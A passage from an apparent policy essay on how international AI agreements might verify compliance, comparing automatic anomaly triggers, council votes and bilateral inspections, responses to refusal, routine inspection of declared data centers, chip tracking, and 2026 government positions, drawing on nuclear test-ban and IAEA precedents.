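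Someone would also have to choose the trigger, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave to later work. At the false-alarm rate used in the worked request, inspectors would visit more than 40 innocent sites for each undeclared cluster they found. If inspections required a vote, a government could first argue that a flagged building was obviously a bitcoin mine. Under an automatic rule, the inspection would be compulsory unless the negotiators had already written an exception for such sites.

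Raising the threshold for inspection would reduce false alarms, but violators would also learn how large a cluster they could build without prompting one. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with technical checks and suggest publishing some details while keeping others secret. That would be hard to do with an inspection threshold, since few governments would accept compulsory inspections under a rule they could not read.

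The trigger would also need frequent revision. The Uppsala researchers estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Each change would reopen the argument about who should expect inspections. To address a similar problem, the MIRI draft allows the head of its technical staff to change the limits on training and cluster size immediately in an emergency. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

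Daley does not discuss automatic triggers by name, but his argument helps explain why they would not take politics out of the decision to inspect. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he argues that measurements can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but governments decide how much remaining uncertainty to accept. His example is muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favored the cheater and said any remaining risk was too much. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but science alone did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

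The same would be true of an anomaly threshold. A 2% false-alarm rate can be measured, but whether it is acceptable depends on how much a government fears a secret cluster and how much it fears foreign inspectors.

Making this judgment in advance still helps, because governments that do not know which site will be flagged have less reason to bend the standard to protect a friend or embarrass a rival. This advantage is smaller for AI than for most things, since the United States and China already know that many of the flagged sites would be theirs.

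They might therefore refuse to join. China refused to sign the test ban if 26 votes were enough to order an inspection, and an automatic trigger would require no votes. Even perfect triggers would be of little use if the states with the most chips stayed out.

A better rule might have the anomaly trigger a mandatory request for an explanation instead of an inspection. If the explanation was inadequate, the inspection would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it, much as in Iran's 1996 draft of the test ban. Most innocent sites could be cleared without an inspection, and no state would have to make an accusation. But somebody would still have to judge the explanation. If the technical staff did, rejecting one from the United States or China would come very close to an accusation, and the governments that negotiated the test ban deliberately kept that power from the treaty's staff.

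### A vote, or a deal between two states

A vote lets governments weigh things that no formula covers, such as a convincing explanation or a source with a history of being wrong. It also gives the inspection more authority, because a state can more easily dismiss one rival's suspicion as a pretext for spying than the judgment of 30 governments from several regions. Governments may also be more willing to join if they know nobody can send inspectors without broad support.

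However, a vote would probably work less well for AI than for nuclear tests. Few countries have very large clusters, so most members of a broad council would be voting on inspections they would never face. The United States and China would probably object to being outvoted and might reject a council large enough to be impartial, which helps explain why the MIRI draft gives each of them a veto. But a veto would also let them protect themselves from inspection.

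Pairs of states could avoid this problem by agreeing to inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The later New START treaty let the United States and Russia carry out 18 on-site inspections a year, as Wasil and colleagues report. Under both treaties, each side could inspect without accusing the other of anything or winning a vote.

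In the Uppsala database, 95% of bilateral treaties use the states' own inspectors, while 47% of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution. Retaliation is also less of a worry when inspections are reciprocal, because both sides expect visits from the start.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state may trust third-party inspectors more than a rival's inspectors not to steal secrets or tamper with equipment. But a third party might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example with a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

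An agreement between two states also covers only their own territory. An American or Chinese company could rent chips in the Gulf, or train one model in several countries at once. Daley therefore treats the two-state agreement as a simplified case and expects a real one to need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. The United States and China could still start with an agreement between themselves, because they have the most to verify and would not have to wait for other countries.

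### If the state refuses

North Korea kept its suspected sites closed in 1993 although the IAEA's Board had demanded access, and an AI agreement would have no obvious way to force entry either. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume that a state refusing to cooperate had broken the rules, or could make the refusal itself a violation. Other governments would then not have to prove what was in the building. But this would also put pressure on an innocent state that was only protecting a military data center, so the agreement would have to offer such a state another way to show that it was complying.

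For ambiguous evidence, they describe a series of steps that a verifier could take before any punishment:

- ask for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts;
- look more closely at the site, company or staff in question;
- use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows;
- in extreme cases, demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

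The demand to switch off a suspected cluster has no counterpart under the test ban, because an explosion is over before anyone can object. A shutdown would keep the operator from finishing a model while diplomats argued about access, and thermal images could help check from outside whether the site had cooled. But a pause would be very expensive, and a state that refused to let inspectors in might well reject a shutdown too.

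Daley cautions that an agreement provides no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model. He wants a rapid challenge process and penalties that increase gradually, such as more inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market. Agreeing on both in advance would save weeks of bargaining, and moderate penalties are more credible than the military strikes in the MIRI draft.

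### Routine visits to declared sites

The attention to suspicious sites may be somewhat misplaced, because if nuclear verification is a guide, inspectors will spend nearly all their time at sites that states have declared. The Uppsala researchers count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But the agency is publicly known to have demanded a special inspection of an unwilling state only once.

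The MIRI draft would require each state to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, with locations, chip types and serial numbers where available. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Chip use would be verified continuously through resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If the technical staff could not tell whether chips were being used for something forbidden, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

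Routine visits don't imply that anyone is suspected of cheating, which avoids much of the political difficulty. They also cover the places where cheating might be easiest. A company that already has 100,000 chips in a declared building could break a limit on training without any new construction, so satellite pictures would show no change.

They could also make inspections on suspicion more effective. If a state's records showed that it had received 50,000 chips and inspectors could find only 40,000, the missing 10,000 would be strong grounds for looking elsewhere, as the mismatched samples were in North Korea. Baker and colleagues propose checking where randomly sampled chips are and who owns them, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. They consider this a more robust way to find hidden clusters than satellite images followed by an inspection. They doubt that images would reveal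 underwater data centers or computing spread over many small sites.

How much each kind of inspection matters depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues explain that a limit on how much computing power a state may own can be verified without knowing what the chips are doing. The verifier only has to collect declarations and check that there are no undeclared clusters, so most of the work is finding hidden sites. If the rule concerns training or safety tests, the verifier also has to know what happens inside the declared buildings, because a search for hidden sites would miss any cheating there.

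Routine inspection would not be easier to establish, though. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools and used three to show how their prospects for AI differ. Krawec considers a confidential inventory of each data center's hardware less feasible for now, rating it low because a central body would need the power to demand it. A public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping records rates high because researchers could build it without any government's consent. The IAEA updates its own database of this kind twice a day. A public database would therefore be the easiest tool to start with and could help people notice unexplained sites, but the inventories that would help explain those sites would probably come later.

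### Where governments stand

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

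"Independent checks" could mean anything from a private auditor testing a company's model at the company's invitation to a foreign inspector entering a data center over the host government's objections. The first already has some support in national policy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. The second would require governments to give up much more control.

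The Board's own brief is closer to the first. It lists audits by people among four ways to verify AI, and describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check for this notice before providing the computing power. The brief includes no procedure for inspecting a suspected site, and it warns that governments may resist verification as interference in their domestic affairs. It does not commit the UN or any member state.

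The United States seems a long way from accepting inspections. On 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The political will for the draft treaty does not yet exist, as its drafters acknowledge.

MIRI therefore suggests that the United States and China start with steps that involve no foreign inspectors. The two governments would promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, track chips within their own borders and share limited information. Later they would notify each other before major training runs, and then test verification methods together before agreeing to binding limits. Even the first stage would help remote detection, because a government that knows where its chips are can explain an unusual building much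 more quickly when another government asks about it.
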